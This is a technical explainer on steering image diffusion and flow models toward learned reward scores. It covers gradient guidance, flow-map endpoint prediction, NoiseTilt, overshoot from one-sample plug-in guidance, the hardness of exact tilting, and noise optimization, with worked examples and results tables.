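At $w_t = 0$ the base model samples without guidance, and a larger weight pushes samples harder toward high scores. In the derivation, $w_t$ equals $\lambda$ times a factor that the noise schedule determines. In practice people tune it by hand, so a given weight no longer corresponds to a known reward-tilted distribution.

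Scorers' scales differ so much that a weight that suits one can be useless for another. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) steers toward a weighted sum of four scores, with weights of 5 for HPSv2, 1 for ImageReward, 0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for the CLIP score. It also rescales the gradient to the size of the generator's velocity, so that one setting works across scorers. The drawback is that the guidance stays just as strong where the score is nearly flat and its gradient carries little information.

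### Guessing the finished image

Ordinary scorers are trained on finished images, so their scores are meaningless early in sampling, when $x_t$ is almost pure noise. Estimating the finished image first gives the scorer an input closer to its training data, but at high noise levels the estimate is still a blurred average of possible images.

Take a single pixel that is black ($-1$) or white ($1$) with equal probability. The best estimate is

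$$\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a_t x_t}{\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

With $a_t = 0.3$, $\sigma_t = 0.95$ and $x_t = 0.3$, this comes to about 0.10, a middle gray that the pixel never has in a finished image. Late in sampling, with $a_t = 0.95$, $\sigma_t = 0.3$ and $x_t = 0.95$, it is practically 1. In a whole picture, the same averaging blurs shapes. If the noisy image could still become a duck facing left or a duck facing right, the estimate is a smudge with two faint heads. The gradient is the direction that most improves the smudge's score, and following it may not improve either duck.

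For the flow models that Huang and colleagues study, the estimate is also the point the sampler would reach if it took one step to the end at its current velocity. The true path usually curves, so that step ends at a different point than the path does.

The estimate is therefore worst when guidance could change the most. A sampler settles the layout of a picture early, at high noise. By the time the estimate is sharp, guidance can change mostly texture and fine detail.

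The standard method also puts this one estimate in place of the average in the exact guidance term:

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big] \;\approx\; \nabla \log e^{\lambda r(\hat{x}_0)} = \lambda \nabla r(\hat{x}_0).$$

This is the kind of plug-in estimate that Dandapanthula and Boffi link to overshoot.

### Higher scores without visible changes

CLIP-based scorers typically shrink an image to 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. Suppose that raising any one of them by a single brightness level out of 255 changes the score by only 0.00001, up for some and down for others. Shifting every number by one level in its favorable direction then raises the score by 1.5. On a Bradley–Terry scale, this increase predicts that 82 percent of people would choose the new image, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart. Shifting every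 number by one level at random would typically change the score by only about 0.004, because most of the effects would cancel. The gradient gives the favorable direction for each number, so the tiny effects add up. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples, and have known since 2013 that they fool image classifiers.

Guidance does not apply the pixel gradient directly. The gradient first passes back through the generator, which filters it. Differentiating the identity for $D_t$ shows what an ideal denoiser does to it:

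$$g_t = \frac{a_t}{\sigma_t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)\, \nabla r(\hat{x}_0).$$

The covariance describes how the finished images that are still possible differ from one another. If none of them differ by a particular faint checkerboard pattern, multiplying the gradient by the covariance removes that pattern. Changes in lighting or color remain, because plausible images do differ in those ways. Huang and colleagues similarly prove that if all finished images lie on a smooth surface and the prediction of the final image is exact, backpropagating through the prediction removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Real images lie near such a surface at best, and a trained network only approximates an exact denoiser, so some of the invisible pattern remains in the gradient.

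Later denoising steps filter the gradient's changes again. The generator tends to remove a pattern much fainter than the remaining noise, because it treats the pattern as noise. It treats a broad change of shape or color as part of the picture, so it keeps the change and fills in matching detail. A fine pattern added in the last few steps can reach the finished image, because little noise remains and few steps are left to remove the pattern. Denoising also doesn't remove exploits that look natural, such as increased saturation when the scorer overrates saturated colors.

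Huang and colleagues tested the timing of guidance by applying it during only part of the run. They used a version of FLUX and evaluated the images on GenEval, whose object detector played no part in the guidance. With 100 network evaluations per image, guiding the whole run scored 0.779, while guiding only the first quarter scored 0.800. With 30 evaluations, the scores were 0.748 and 0.768. Each score is the best from several settings, so these small differences should be treated with some caution. Their sample images also show artifacts when guidance continues to the end, which GenEval would mostly not detect because it does not measure how good an image looks.

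### From classifier guidance to loss-guided diffusion

Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol made popular in 2021, avoided guessing the finished image. They trained a classifier on noisy images, so that it could recognize, say, a goldfish at every noise level, and added its gradient to the sampler:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

This is Bayes' rule for a class $y$. It is also the reward tilt with $r(x_0) = \log p(y \mid x_0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, because averaging $p(y \mid x_0)$ over the possible finished images gives exactly $p(y \mid x_t)$. The noisy classifier learns that average during training, so sampling doesn't require approximating it.

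Classifier guidance needs a separate classifier for every goal, trained at every noise level. ImageReward or PickScore would need the same retraining. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) reports a similar requirement in text generation, where methods that cannot predict the finished text need a classifier trained across the whole noising process.

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), from 2022, replaced the noisy classifier with the one-step estimate. It was designed to restore damaged photographs, and its "score" measured how well the estimate matched the damaged photograph. Universal guidance (Bansal et al., 2023) applied the same idea to off-the-shelf networks such as object detectors, face recognizers and CLIP. It could also add noise back and repeat a step, which gave more chances to produce a plausible image that followed the guidance.

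Loss-guided diffusion, also from 2023, tried to repair the single guess. It treats the unknown finished image as a Gaussian cloud around the estimate, draws $n$ points from the cloud, and uses

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r(\hat{x}_0 + v_t z_i)}, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $v_t$ sets the width of the cloud. (A loss is a score with its sign reversed.) The generator runs only once per step, while the scorer runs $n$ times. With $v_t = 0$ the formula reduces to standard guidance. The cloud accounts for uncertainty, but its points are not alternative ducks. They are copies of the same two-headed smudge with different static on top, so the scorer still sees images unlike those it learned from.

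### Predicting the end of the path

A flow map is a generator trained to jump from any point on a sampling path to any later point, including the end. It can turn a very noisy image into a sharp prediction in one to four evaluations. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues trained one from FLUX in about four hours on eight GPUs (*Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, 2025).

Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT) runs many images in parallel. It scores each predicted endpoint, adds the score's gradient, and periodically drops low-scoring candidates and copies high-scoring ones. In the main test, the score was a vision-language model's output on whether the prompt was a correct caption. The evaluation used a larger model and UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts. FLUX alone satisfied 61.8 percent of the criteria, and best-of-N reached 73.8 percent with 11,520 network evaluations. FMTT with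 the blurry one-step estimate reached 72.9 percent with the same number of evaluations, so the gradient brought no benefit. With a one-step flow map, FMTT reached 74.9 percent using a third of the evaluations.

In one experiment, Sabour and colleagues rewarded images for being black everywhere outside a chosen shape. Guidance with the one-step estimate darkened the area outside the shape but often left objects there, whereas guidance with the flow map's sharper prediction moved the whole scene inside the shape. Moving the scene requires a useful gradient while the layout can still change.

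Gradients are not always needed to get the highest score. On UniGenBench++, plain best-of-N on FLUX Schnell, another fast version of FLUX, gave the best result. A flow map also does not correct flaws in the scorer. Sabour and colleagues found they had to word their yes/no questions in detail to stop the search from exploiting loopholes, and the question for this benchmark included an instruction to answer no if the image was blurry.

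Huang and colleagues' method, Flow Map Reward Guidance, mostly follows a single path instead of running many images in parallel. It alternates a flow-map jump with a gradient step computed at the predicted endpoint. In their tests, it reached 0.770 on GenEval in 5.5 seconds per image, while FMTT took 337.5 seconds to reach 0.771 and best-of-32 took 13.1 seconds to reach 0.758. Sabour and colleagues report 0.79 for FMTT with their own flow map. Some of Flow Map Reward Guidance's gain comes from selection, because it starts three paths and keeps the most promising one about halfway through the guided steps.

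A variant that uses less compute skips backpropagation through the generator and adds the scorer's gradient directly at the predicted endpoint. It reached 0.766 with 100 evaluations, compared with 0.800 for the full method, and produced more artifacts. This is expected if the generator filters the gradient, but the two variants also used different step settings.

Exact guidance for an SDE sampler averages over many possible endpoints for each noisy image, but an ordinary flow map gives only one. *Diamond Maps* (2026) uses stochastic flow maps, which can draw several sharp endpoints from the same noisy image. When built on the FLUX flow map, it needs two network evaluations per sampled endpoint at each guided step, so four samples at each of five steps would take 40 evaluations.

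### NoiseTilt: steering through the noise

Hwang and colleagues locate a problem in the update itself. In ordinary sampling, the difference between $x_{t-1}$ and $\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$, divided by $s_t$, is pure Gaussian noise. Standard guidance turns it into

$$\varepsilon_t + \frac{w_t}{s_t}\, g_t,$$

and $g_t$ is a structured pattern. The next step therefore starts from an image slightly unlike those the generator saw in training, and the error can build up. NoiseTilt leaves $\mu_\theta$ alone and puts the gradient into the noise:

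$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + s_t\big(\sqrt{\rho}\; W(g_t) + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_t\big).$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of guidance. The operator $W$ makes the gradient resemble random noise while keeping some of its direction, and it leaves real Gaussian noise almost unchanged. It divides the gradient array into small tiles, sorts the values within each tile and then across tiles, clips any value outside the range expected of Gaussian noise at 99.99 percent confidence, and returns the values to their original positions. It also corrects the average and spread of each tile, and repeats the procedure on transformed versions of the array, where stripes and other repeating patterns are easier to detect.

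With the aesthetic predictor as target scorer, rescaling the gradient to match only the overall size of the noise raised the target score from 6.03 to 7.10 but lowered ImageReward from 1.05 to 0.89. The full operator raised the target score to 7.45 and ImageReward to 1.26.

The guided noise looks typical but is extremely improbable as a random draw. At the resolution Hwang and colleagues used, a FLUX latent has $N = 65{,}536$ numbers, so a noise vector has a length of about 256. In their example, $W(g_t)$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the gradient, but that still gives it a component of 25.6 along the gradient, compared with about 1 for random noise. At $\rho = 0.3$, the setting for their main image tests, the step moves 14 standard deviations in that direction.

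The KL divergence makes the same point. If $W(g_t)$ has the usual length of noise, the divergence of one guided step from the base model's step is

$$-\frac{N}{2}\log(1-\rho) \approx 11{,}700,$$

compared with 2.5 for the finished images of best-of-32. The finished images of NoiseTilt may diverge far less, since many different noise patterns can lead to similar pictures. Still, keeping the center of each step does not by itself keep the output close to the base model.

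Hwang and colleagues first optimized the aesthetic predictor's score on 45 animal prompts with FLUX. SVDD, one of their comparison methods, draws 20 versions of the noise at each step and keeps the one whose estimated image scores highest.

| Method | Network evaluations | Aesthetic predictor (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX alone | 25 | 6.03 | 21.44 | 0.276 | 1.05 | 0.964 |
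| Best-of-20 | 500 | 6.73 | 21.97 | 0.289 | 1.14 | 0.960 |
| Standard guidance, best of 20 runs | 500 | 6.76 | 21.91 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 21.77 | 0.281 | 1.03 | 0.951 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 7.45 | 22.00 | 0.293 | 1.26 | 0.973 |
| NoiseTilt, best of 20 runs | 500 | 7.97 | 21.97 | 0.293 | 1.17 | 0.961 |

At $\rho = 0.1$, NoiseTilt's target score of 7.11 was close to SVDD's, but it had a higher ImageReward (1.24 against 1.03).

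Guidance that is too strong can lower the scores it does not target. At $\rho = 1$, where the gradient supplies all the noise, the target score rose to 7.76, but ImageReward fell to 0.96 and VQAScore to 0.949, both lower than for FLUX without guidance. Guidance can therefore over-optimize the scorer even when the noise passes the tests for typicality.

The results are more mixed with PickScore as the target, on 100 complex prompts:

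| Method | Network evaluations | PickScore (target) | Aesthetic predictor | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX alone | 25 | 20.54 | 5.47 | 0.232 | 0.17 | 0.801 |
| Best-of-20 | 500 | 21.46 | 5.86 | 0.262 | 0.69 | 0.802 |
| SVDD | 500 | 22.04 | 5.87 | 0.270 | 0.76 | 0.820 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 22.24 | 5.77 | 0.260 | 0.53 | 0.821 |
| NoiseTilt, best of 20 runs | 500 | 23.27 | 5.90 | 0.282 | 0.74 | 0.802 |

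With 500 evaluations, NoiseTilt raised PickScore by 2.73 over FLUX alone, three times the gain from plain best-of-20. ImageReward rose by almost the same amount with both methods, 0.57 for NoiseTilt and 0.52 for best-of-20, and VQAScore did not improve with either. Much of the extra PickScore gain therefore looks specific to PickScore. HPSv2 also rose more with NoiseTilt than with best-of-20, but it is too similar to PickScore to be a strong check. Hwang and colleagues collected no human ratings that could show whether people prefer the higher-scoring images.

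They describe NoiseTilt as using one-twentieth of the compute because it needs only 25 evaluations to beat the target scores that other methods reach with 500. That count appears to leave out backpropagation. In Huang and colleagues' timings, an evaluation with guidance took about two and a half times as long as one without, which would reduce the saving over gradient-free search to roughly eightfold. The operator $W$ adds only 0.07 seconds to a guided FLUX step of 0.87 seconds, so 25 steps take about 24 seconds.

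## Why gradient guidance overshoots even a correct score

Standard guidance and NoiseTilt both take the scorer's gradient at a single guess of the finished image. In June 2026, Dandapanthula and Boffi showed that this shortcut can push samples too far even when the score contains no errors. This section follows their notation, in which time $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image $x_1$.

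### One guess in place of an average

Exact guidance adds the gradient of

$$\log h_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_1)} \mid x_t = x\big].$$

Nobody can compute this average for a real generator, so practical methods draw $k$ possible finished images and use the plug-in estimate

$$\hat h_t(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\lambda r(x_1^{(i)})}.$$

Each sample costs extra computation, so $k$ is usually small and often 1.

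Differentiating $\log h_t$ shows what goes wrong. If each possible finished image is a smooth function of $x_t$ and some random numbers, then

$$\nabla \log h_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\lambda \nabla_{x_t} r(x_1) \mid x_t\big], \qquad w = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x_1)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_1)} \mid x_t]}.$$

Exact guidance is a weighted average of gradients, in which high-scoring finished images count far more than low-scoring ones. With one sample, the weight becomes $e^{\lambda r}/e^{\lambda r} = 1$, so a low-scoring image counts as much as a high-scoring one. Near a peak of the score, high-scoring images have small gradients because the score flattens there. Exact guidance gives these images more weight, so it is gentler than one-sample guidance.

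Taking more denoising steps does not remove this error. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the random part averages out as the steps get smaller, and that the sampler then follows a path determined by the biased average.

### A Gaussian example

In a simplified case, the image is a single number $x$. The base distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the score is $r(x) = -(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $x = a$.

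The exact tilt is again Gaussian. It moves the mean a fraction

$$\frac{2\lambda\sigma^2}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

of the way from $\mu$ to $a$ and leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/(1+2\lambda\sigma^2)$. One-sample guidance also produces a Gaussian, but it moves the mean by the fraction

$$\sqrt{\pi\lambda\sigma^2}\; e^{-\lambda\sigma^2}\, \mathrm{erfi}\big(\sqrt{\lambda\sigma^2}\big), \qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{s^2} ds,$$

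and leaves a variance of $\sigma^2 e^{-2\lambda\sigma^2}$.

For $\lambda\sigma^2 = 1$, the exact tilt moves the mean 67 percent of the way to the optimum and keeps 33 percent of the variance. One-sample guidance moves the mean about 108 percent of the way, past the optimum, and keeps only about 14 percent of the variance. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$, $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the formulas give:

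| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Average score | KL divergence from base | Average score minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 | −10.00 | 0 | −10.00 |
| Exact tilt | 2.00 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.22 | −3.55 |
| One-sample guidance | 3.23 | 0.14 | −0.19 | 5.78 | −5.97 |

One-sample guidance gets a better average target score than the correct sampler, so anyone comparing them by that score alone would choose the wrong one. The last column shows the quantity that the tilt maximizes, which is lower for one-sample guidance.

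Following a gradient uphill can carry the mean past the peak because guidance depends on an average of possible endpoints. This average lies closer to the middle of the base distribution than the point where the deterministic sampler will end up. Guidance keeps pushing until the average reaches $a$, but by then the sampler is on course to end beyond $a$.

Flow maps, which predict the actual endpoint, remove this problem. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyze the guidance rule of Huang and colleagues and find that it never moves the mean past the optimum. The variance still collapses, because the rule still relies on a single predicted endpoint. With the table's numbers, the formula moves the mean 96 percent of the way and leaves 0.2 percent of the variance.

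### When the bias is large, small or reversed

The size and direction of the bias depend on how the score curves. If the score is linear, its gradient is the same for every finished image, and the weights make no difference. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the plug-in estimate is unbiased for a linear score on a Gaussian. If the score curves upward, as $r(x) = x^2$ does, the high-scoring images have the largest gradients and one-sample guidance is too weak. Overshoot therefore arises from scores that curve downward, as every smooth score does around a peak.

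A bound in *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) helps to show when the bias matters. If the gradient of a function $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_t]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_1) \mid x_t\big] \le \frac{L}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_t).$$

The trace adds up the remaining variance of all the pixels. The bound is loosest early in sampling, when the finished image is still uncertain, and tightens to zero at the end. The LAION aesthetic predictor has the same problem because, although it is linear in CLIP's image vector, CLIP's encoder is not linear in the pixels.

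Image restoration provides evidence from real pictures without a learned scorer, because the formula for the damage is known. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested DPS, the one-guess method described earlier, on photographs reduced to an eighth of their width and height. Its restorations varied much less than those of a diffusion model trained for the task. The researchers conclude that DPS behaves more like a search for the single most probable restoration than like random sampling.

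The same experiment also shows why people keep using strong guidance, which can produce good individual pictures even when the sampler gets the distribution badly wrong. Raising the guidance weight from 0.05 to 4.8 moved the guidance further from the trained model's gradient, but it improved FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs, from 131 to 58.

### Why more samples barely help

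The plug-in estimate becomes exact as $k$ goes to infinity. For the Gaussian example, however, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using $k$ samples instead of one shifts the final output by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. Doubling the bound at $k = 8$ would take $8^4 = 4{,}096$ samples.

The square root comes from a bound on random extremes. The $k$-sample estimate can only reweight the finished images in its sample. In any one direction, the most extreme of $k$ standard Gaussian draws lies on average no more than $\sqrt{2\log k}$ from the center, which is 2.0 for eight draws and 3.7 for a thousand. Exact guidance may depend on images much further out.

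In high dimensions, the gap is too large to close by drawing more samples. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each with a remaining variance of 1 and an expected value three units from its optimum, and that $\lambda = 1$. The exact weighting moves the average finished image two standard deviations closer to the optimum in every coordinate, which is $2\sqrt{10{,}000} = 200$ standard deviations along the straight line to the optimum. Eight samples reach about two standard deviations along that line, and a thousand reach fewer than four.

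Guidance adds time almost in proportion to $k$. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's tests on FLUX, generating an image took about 7 to 15 seconds without guidance, 11 to 23 seconds with one sample, and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

### Choosing between distant modes

A base model's images usually form clusters, or modes, such as different layouts for the same prompt. The exact tilt changes how often each mode appears. Guidance from a few samples mostly cannot do this, because the finished images it draws from a partly formed picture tend to belong to the mode that picture is already heading for. Another mode then has almost no effect on the gradient, however high its score.

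Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for an extreme case. The base distribution has two equal humps, one on each side of zero, and the score is $-R$ for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. An exact sampler lands on the better side with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$, which approaches 1 as $R$ grows. The score is flat except for the jump at zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and can't guide samples to the better side. For any finite $k$, half the samples end up on the wrong side.

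Best-of-N solves the problem by comparing scores instead of gradients. It fails only if all $N$ samples land on the wrong side, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. In simulations, one-sample guidance succeeded 50.2 percent of the time, the best of two 74 percent, the best of four 93 percent and the best of eight 99.6 percent.

Best-of-N does not reproduce the tilt either. The two success rates agree when $2^N - 1 = e^{\lambda R}$. In the simulated case, where $\lambda R = 5$, they agree at about $N = 7$. If $\lambda R = 1$, the tilt should still return the worse side 27 percent of the time, but even best-of-four returns it only 6 percent of the time, so best-of-N also overshoots when $N$ is too large.

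A learned scorer is rarely flat, so the theorem overstates the difficulty for real images. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump, ordinary guidance favored the better mode, and best-of-N strengthened the preference. The error was still large on a two-dimensional checkerboard of 18 separate squares, where the exact tilt toward one region had a total variance of 0.46, compared with 1.93 for one-sample guidance and 1.40 for eight samples. The same method can thus produce samples that are too concentrated within a mode and too spread out across modes.

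Takakura and colleagues avoid the scorer's gradient in a different way. They estimate $\nabla \mathbb{E}[r(x_1) \mid x_t]$, the direction that raises the expected score fastest, by multiplying each sampled score by a term that measures how the sample's probability changes with $x_t$. This works even when the score is a step function, because moving the noisy image changes the probability that the final sample falls on the higher-scoring side. In a test with a two-humped distribution and a step score, their method's samples landed in the right hump but didn't match the exact tilted distribution. A second version, which adds extra noise and a term that pulls samples toward the base distribution, came close.

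For smooth scores, their direction is the average direction of one-sample plug-in guidance. This guidance is a biased estimate of exact guidance but an unbiased estimate of the direction that raises the expected score fastest, so the result counts as an error only if the goal was exact guidance.

### Damping the guidance

In the Gaussian example, the overshoot has a simple correction. Given $x_t$, the finished value is Gaussian with some mean $m$ and remaining variance $V_t$. Averaging the exponential of the score gives

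$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda(x_1-a)^2} \mid x_t\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2\lambda V_t}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda (m-a)^2}{1+2\lambda V_t}\right).$$

The derivative of its logarithm with respect to $m$ is

$$-\frac{2\lambda (m-a)}{1+2\lambda V_t}.$$

One-sample guidance gives $-2\lambda(m-a)$ on average, which is too large by a factor of $1+2\lambda V_t$. The same guidance becomes exact if $\lambda$ is replaced at each step by

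$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda V_t}, \qquad V_t = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2}.$$

At the start, nothing about the finished value is determined, so $V_0 = \sigma^2$, and at the end $V_1 = 0$. When $\lambda\sigma^2 = 1$, the schedule therefore rises from $\lambda/3$ to $\lambda$. If $\sigma = 1$ also holds, it passes $\lambda/2$ halfway through.

Using a smaller constant $\lambda$ does not work as well, although it comes fairly close in this case. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.44 gives the right mean but leaves 41 percent of the variance instead of 33. Multiplying it by 0.55 gives the right variance but moves the mean 77 percent of the way instead of 67. The mismatch grows with stronger tilts. At $\lambda\sigma^2 = 10$, a constant chosen to match the variance moves the mean 23 percent past the optimum.

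Image restoration methods already used a version of this correction. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, compare DPS, which divides the error by the variance of the measurement noise, with methods that add the remaining uncertainty about the image to that variance. For a single number measured directly, the second rule is exactly the damping formula. They found that these Gaussian corrections can still fail when the base distribution has several modes, because some samples ended in modes that contradicted the measurement. They used the true gradient of the base distribution, so errors in a trained network could not explain the failures.

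Damping has other limits. The formula uses one $\sigma$, but images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore treat $\sigma$ as a setting to tune. Damping only partly corrected the overshoot with a score that had two peaks. For the flow-map rule of Huang and colleagues, no schedule of this kind is exact. The derivation also assumes a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. Practical schedules leave some dependence, which by itself causes too little movement and too much variance, so it offsets some of the overshoot.

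### The FLUX.1 experiments

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1 with ImageReward and compared one-sample guidance with and without damping. They show results for three main prompts.

The first example asks for an archaeologist brushing paper talismans in a flooded bunker. Plain FLUX and undamped guidance produced images that looked unnatural or lacked a brush, while damped guidance produced a more natural scene with a visible brush. In the second, the model was prompted for a dull, washed-out Indian market, but ImageReward scored how well the image matched a vibrant one. Undamped guidance brightened the lamps and left the rest washed out, while damped guidance improved the color more evenly. The third asks for a split diorama of a miner above and below ground. Undamped guidance produced a single dramatic scene without the split, while damped guidance kept it.

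These images show that the failures occur on a large modern generator and that the damped settings can avoid them. They do not show how often either happens. Each condition has four images, the prompts were selected for display, and there are no average scores or human ratings for them. The settings also differ from prompt to prompt:

| Prompt | Undamped $\lambda$ | Weaker undamped $\lambda$ | Damping $\sigma$ | Damped strength at the start | Damped strength at the end |
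|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeologist | 100 | 50 | 0.15 | 18 | 100 |
| Market | 50 | 30 | 0.05 | 67 | 100 |
| Split diorama | 100 | 50 | 0.10 | 33 | 100 |

Under the damping formula, guidance for the archaeologist and the diorama began much more weakly than in either undamped setting. With $\sigma = 0.10$, $\lambda$ reaches only 34 halfway through the run, and Dandapanthula and Boffi guided just five of the 28 steps, beginning near the start. The schedule may therefore have acted much like a constant $\lambda$ of about 33, and an undamped run at that strength would have been the most informative comparison. In the market example, damped guidance was stronger than undamped throughout, so weaker guidance cannot explain the improvement.

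They also rescaled every gradient to length 1, as Huang and colleagues do, so $\lambda = 100$ here is a step size and does not correspond to the tilt at $\lambda = 100$. Nobody knows what exact samples from the tilt would look like for these prompts, so the pictures cannot show whether damping brings FLUX closer to them. ImageReward's own errors may also have contributed to the undamped failures. Tests with scores computed directly from pixel values avoid this problem. When the score was blueness, for example, undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damping kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue.

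One FLUX experiment does have quantitative results. The prompt describes a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the scorer is a small vision-language model that judges whether "ECLIPSE" is clearly readable. The table gives the average probability it assigned to "Yes" across 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX alone | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
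| One-sample guidance | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight-sample guidance | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the undamped result as reward hacking, but the average probability fell. Unless the log-odds that guidance optimized rose at the same time, guidance failed to optimize the score. Selection helped far more than damping. The best of four unguided images beat a single damped one, and with best-of-16 selection the differences between methods were within the margin of error.

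Higher scores alone would not show that a sampler avoids overshooting, either. Takakura and colleagues raised ImageReward on FLUX from 0.05 to 1.66 for a prompt about a golden-yellow lion, while SVDD, the search method from the NoiseTilt comparison, reached 0.92. But the overshooting sampler in the Gaussian example also had the higher score.

### How hard exact tilting is

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic scores. If approximations cause the overshoot, then probably no efficient algorithm can avoid them in every case. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite both this paper and a later one from 2026 for the hardness claim, but the proof is in the earlier paper.

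It turns sampling into a number puzzle. Given whole numbers $w_1, \dots, w_d$, can one divide them into two groups with equal sums? Let the base distribution choose each $x_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which assigns every number to a group, and let the score be

$$r(x) = -(d+5)\,(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)^2.$$

The score is zero for an equal division and strongly negative otherwise. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the choice $(+1,-1,-1)$ scores zero because $3 = 1 + 2$. If an equal division exists, a sample from the tilted distribution is an equal division with probability at least 200/201. A fast sampler, even an approximate one, would therefore solve a puzzle for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

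The result is correct but narrower than the short citation suggests. It covers the worst case, where the base distribution consists of $2^d$ isolated points and the numbers involved may be exponentially large, and it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those numbers. The same paper gives an efficient sampler for every linear score and for convex quadratic scores that depend on only a few directions in the image. In the second paper, Moitra and colleagues extend this to other convex scores that depend on only a few directions. If the usual assumptions hold, no efficient method can handle every base model and every score, but this does not show that tilting FLUX toward ImageReward is hard.

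### A flawed score under exact sampling

Even a perfect sampler would inherit the scorer's mistakes. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, give an exact formula for how tilting toward a score $r$ changes true quality $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^\lambda}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p}\!\left(u,\; \frac{e^{\lambda r}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda r}]}\right).$$

For small $\lambda$, the right-hand side is close to $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(u, r)$, so any score that correlates with quality on the base model's images helps. For large $\lambda$, the exponential is far larger for the few highest-scoring images than for the rest, so the result depends mainly on the quality of those few.

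Suppose that 90 percent of a generator's images are ordinary, with score 0 and quality 0. Another 9.9 percent are good, with score 1 and quality 1. The remaining 0.1 percent contain a glitch that the scorer loves, with score 2 and quality $-5$. Score and quality correlate positively, and exact sampling gives:

| $\lambda$ | Share of glitches | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.20 |
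| 2 | 3.2% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 12.3% | −0.01 |
| 5 | 58.6% | −2.54 |

Quality rises and then collapses, even though the sampler makes no errors. Damping cannot prevent this because it is meant to bring the sampler closer to the tilted distribution.

Overshoot can still make such a scorer more dangerous at moderate settings. In the Gaussian example, one-sample guidance at $\lambda = 1$ leaves as little variance as an exact tilt at $\lambda \approx 3.2$. An error of that size would make the generator at $\lambda = 1$ in this table slightly worse than the base model instead of better.

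## Optimizing the starting noise

Damping and extra samples try to repair a guess about the finished image. Noise optimization does without the guess. It searches for noise $z$ that maximizes $r(M(z), c)$ while the generator $M$ stays frozen. The search usually starts from an ordinary random draw. Each round generates a finished image, scores it and moves the noise a little in the direction that raises the score. By the chain rule, this direction is

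$$\nabla_z r(M(z)) = J_M(z)^\top\, \nabla_x r(x)\Big|_{x = M(z)},$$

where the Jacobian $J_M(z)$ records how each number in the image responds to a small change in each number in the noise.

Noise optimization gives the scorer only finished images, so it avoids the blurred, two-headed predictions of one-step guidance. Guidance also makes only a single pass, so a layout settled early stays fixed, whereas noise optimization repeats the whole pass dozens of times and can still move the subject in the last one. However, each round requires a full generation and backpropagation through it.

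### Can a frozen generator produce a bad image?

Every candidate is an output of the base model, but that alone does not guarantee that the picture will look normal. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) argue that a well-calibrated frozen generator should not show reward hacking as long as the noise stays close to the distribution the generator was trained on.

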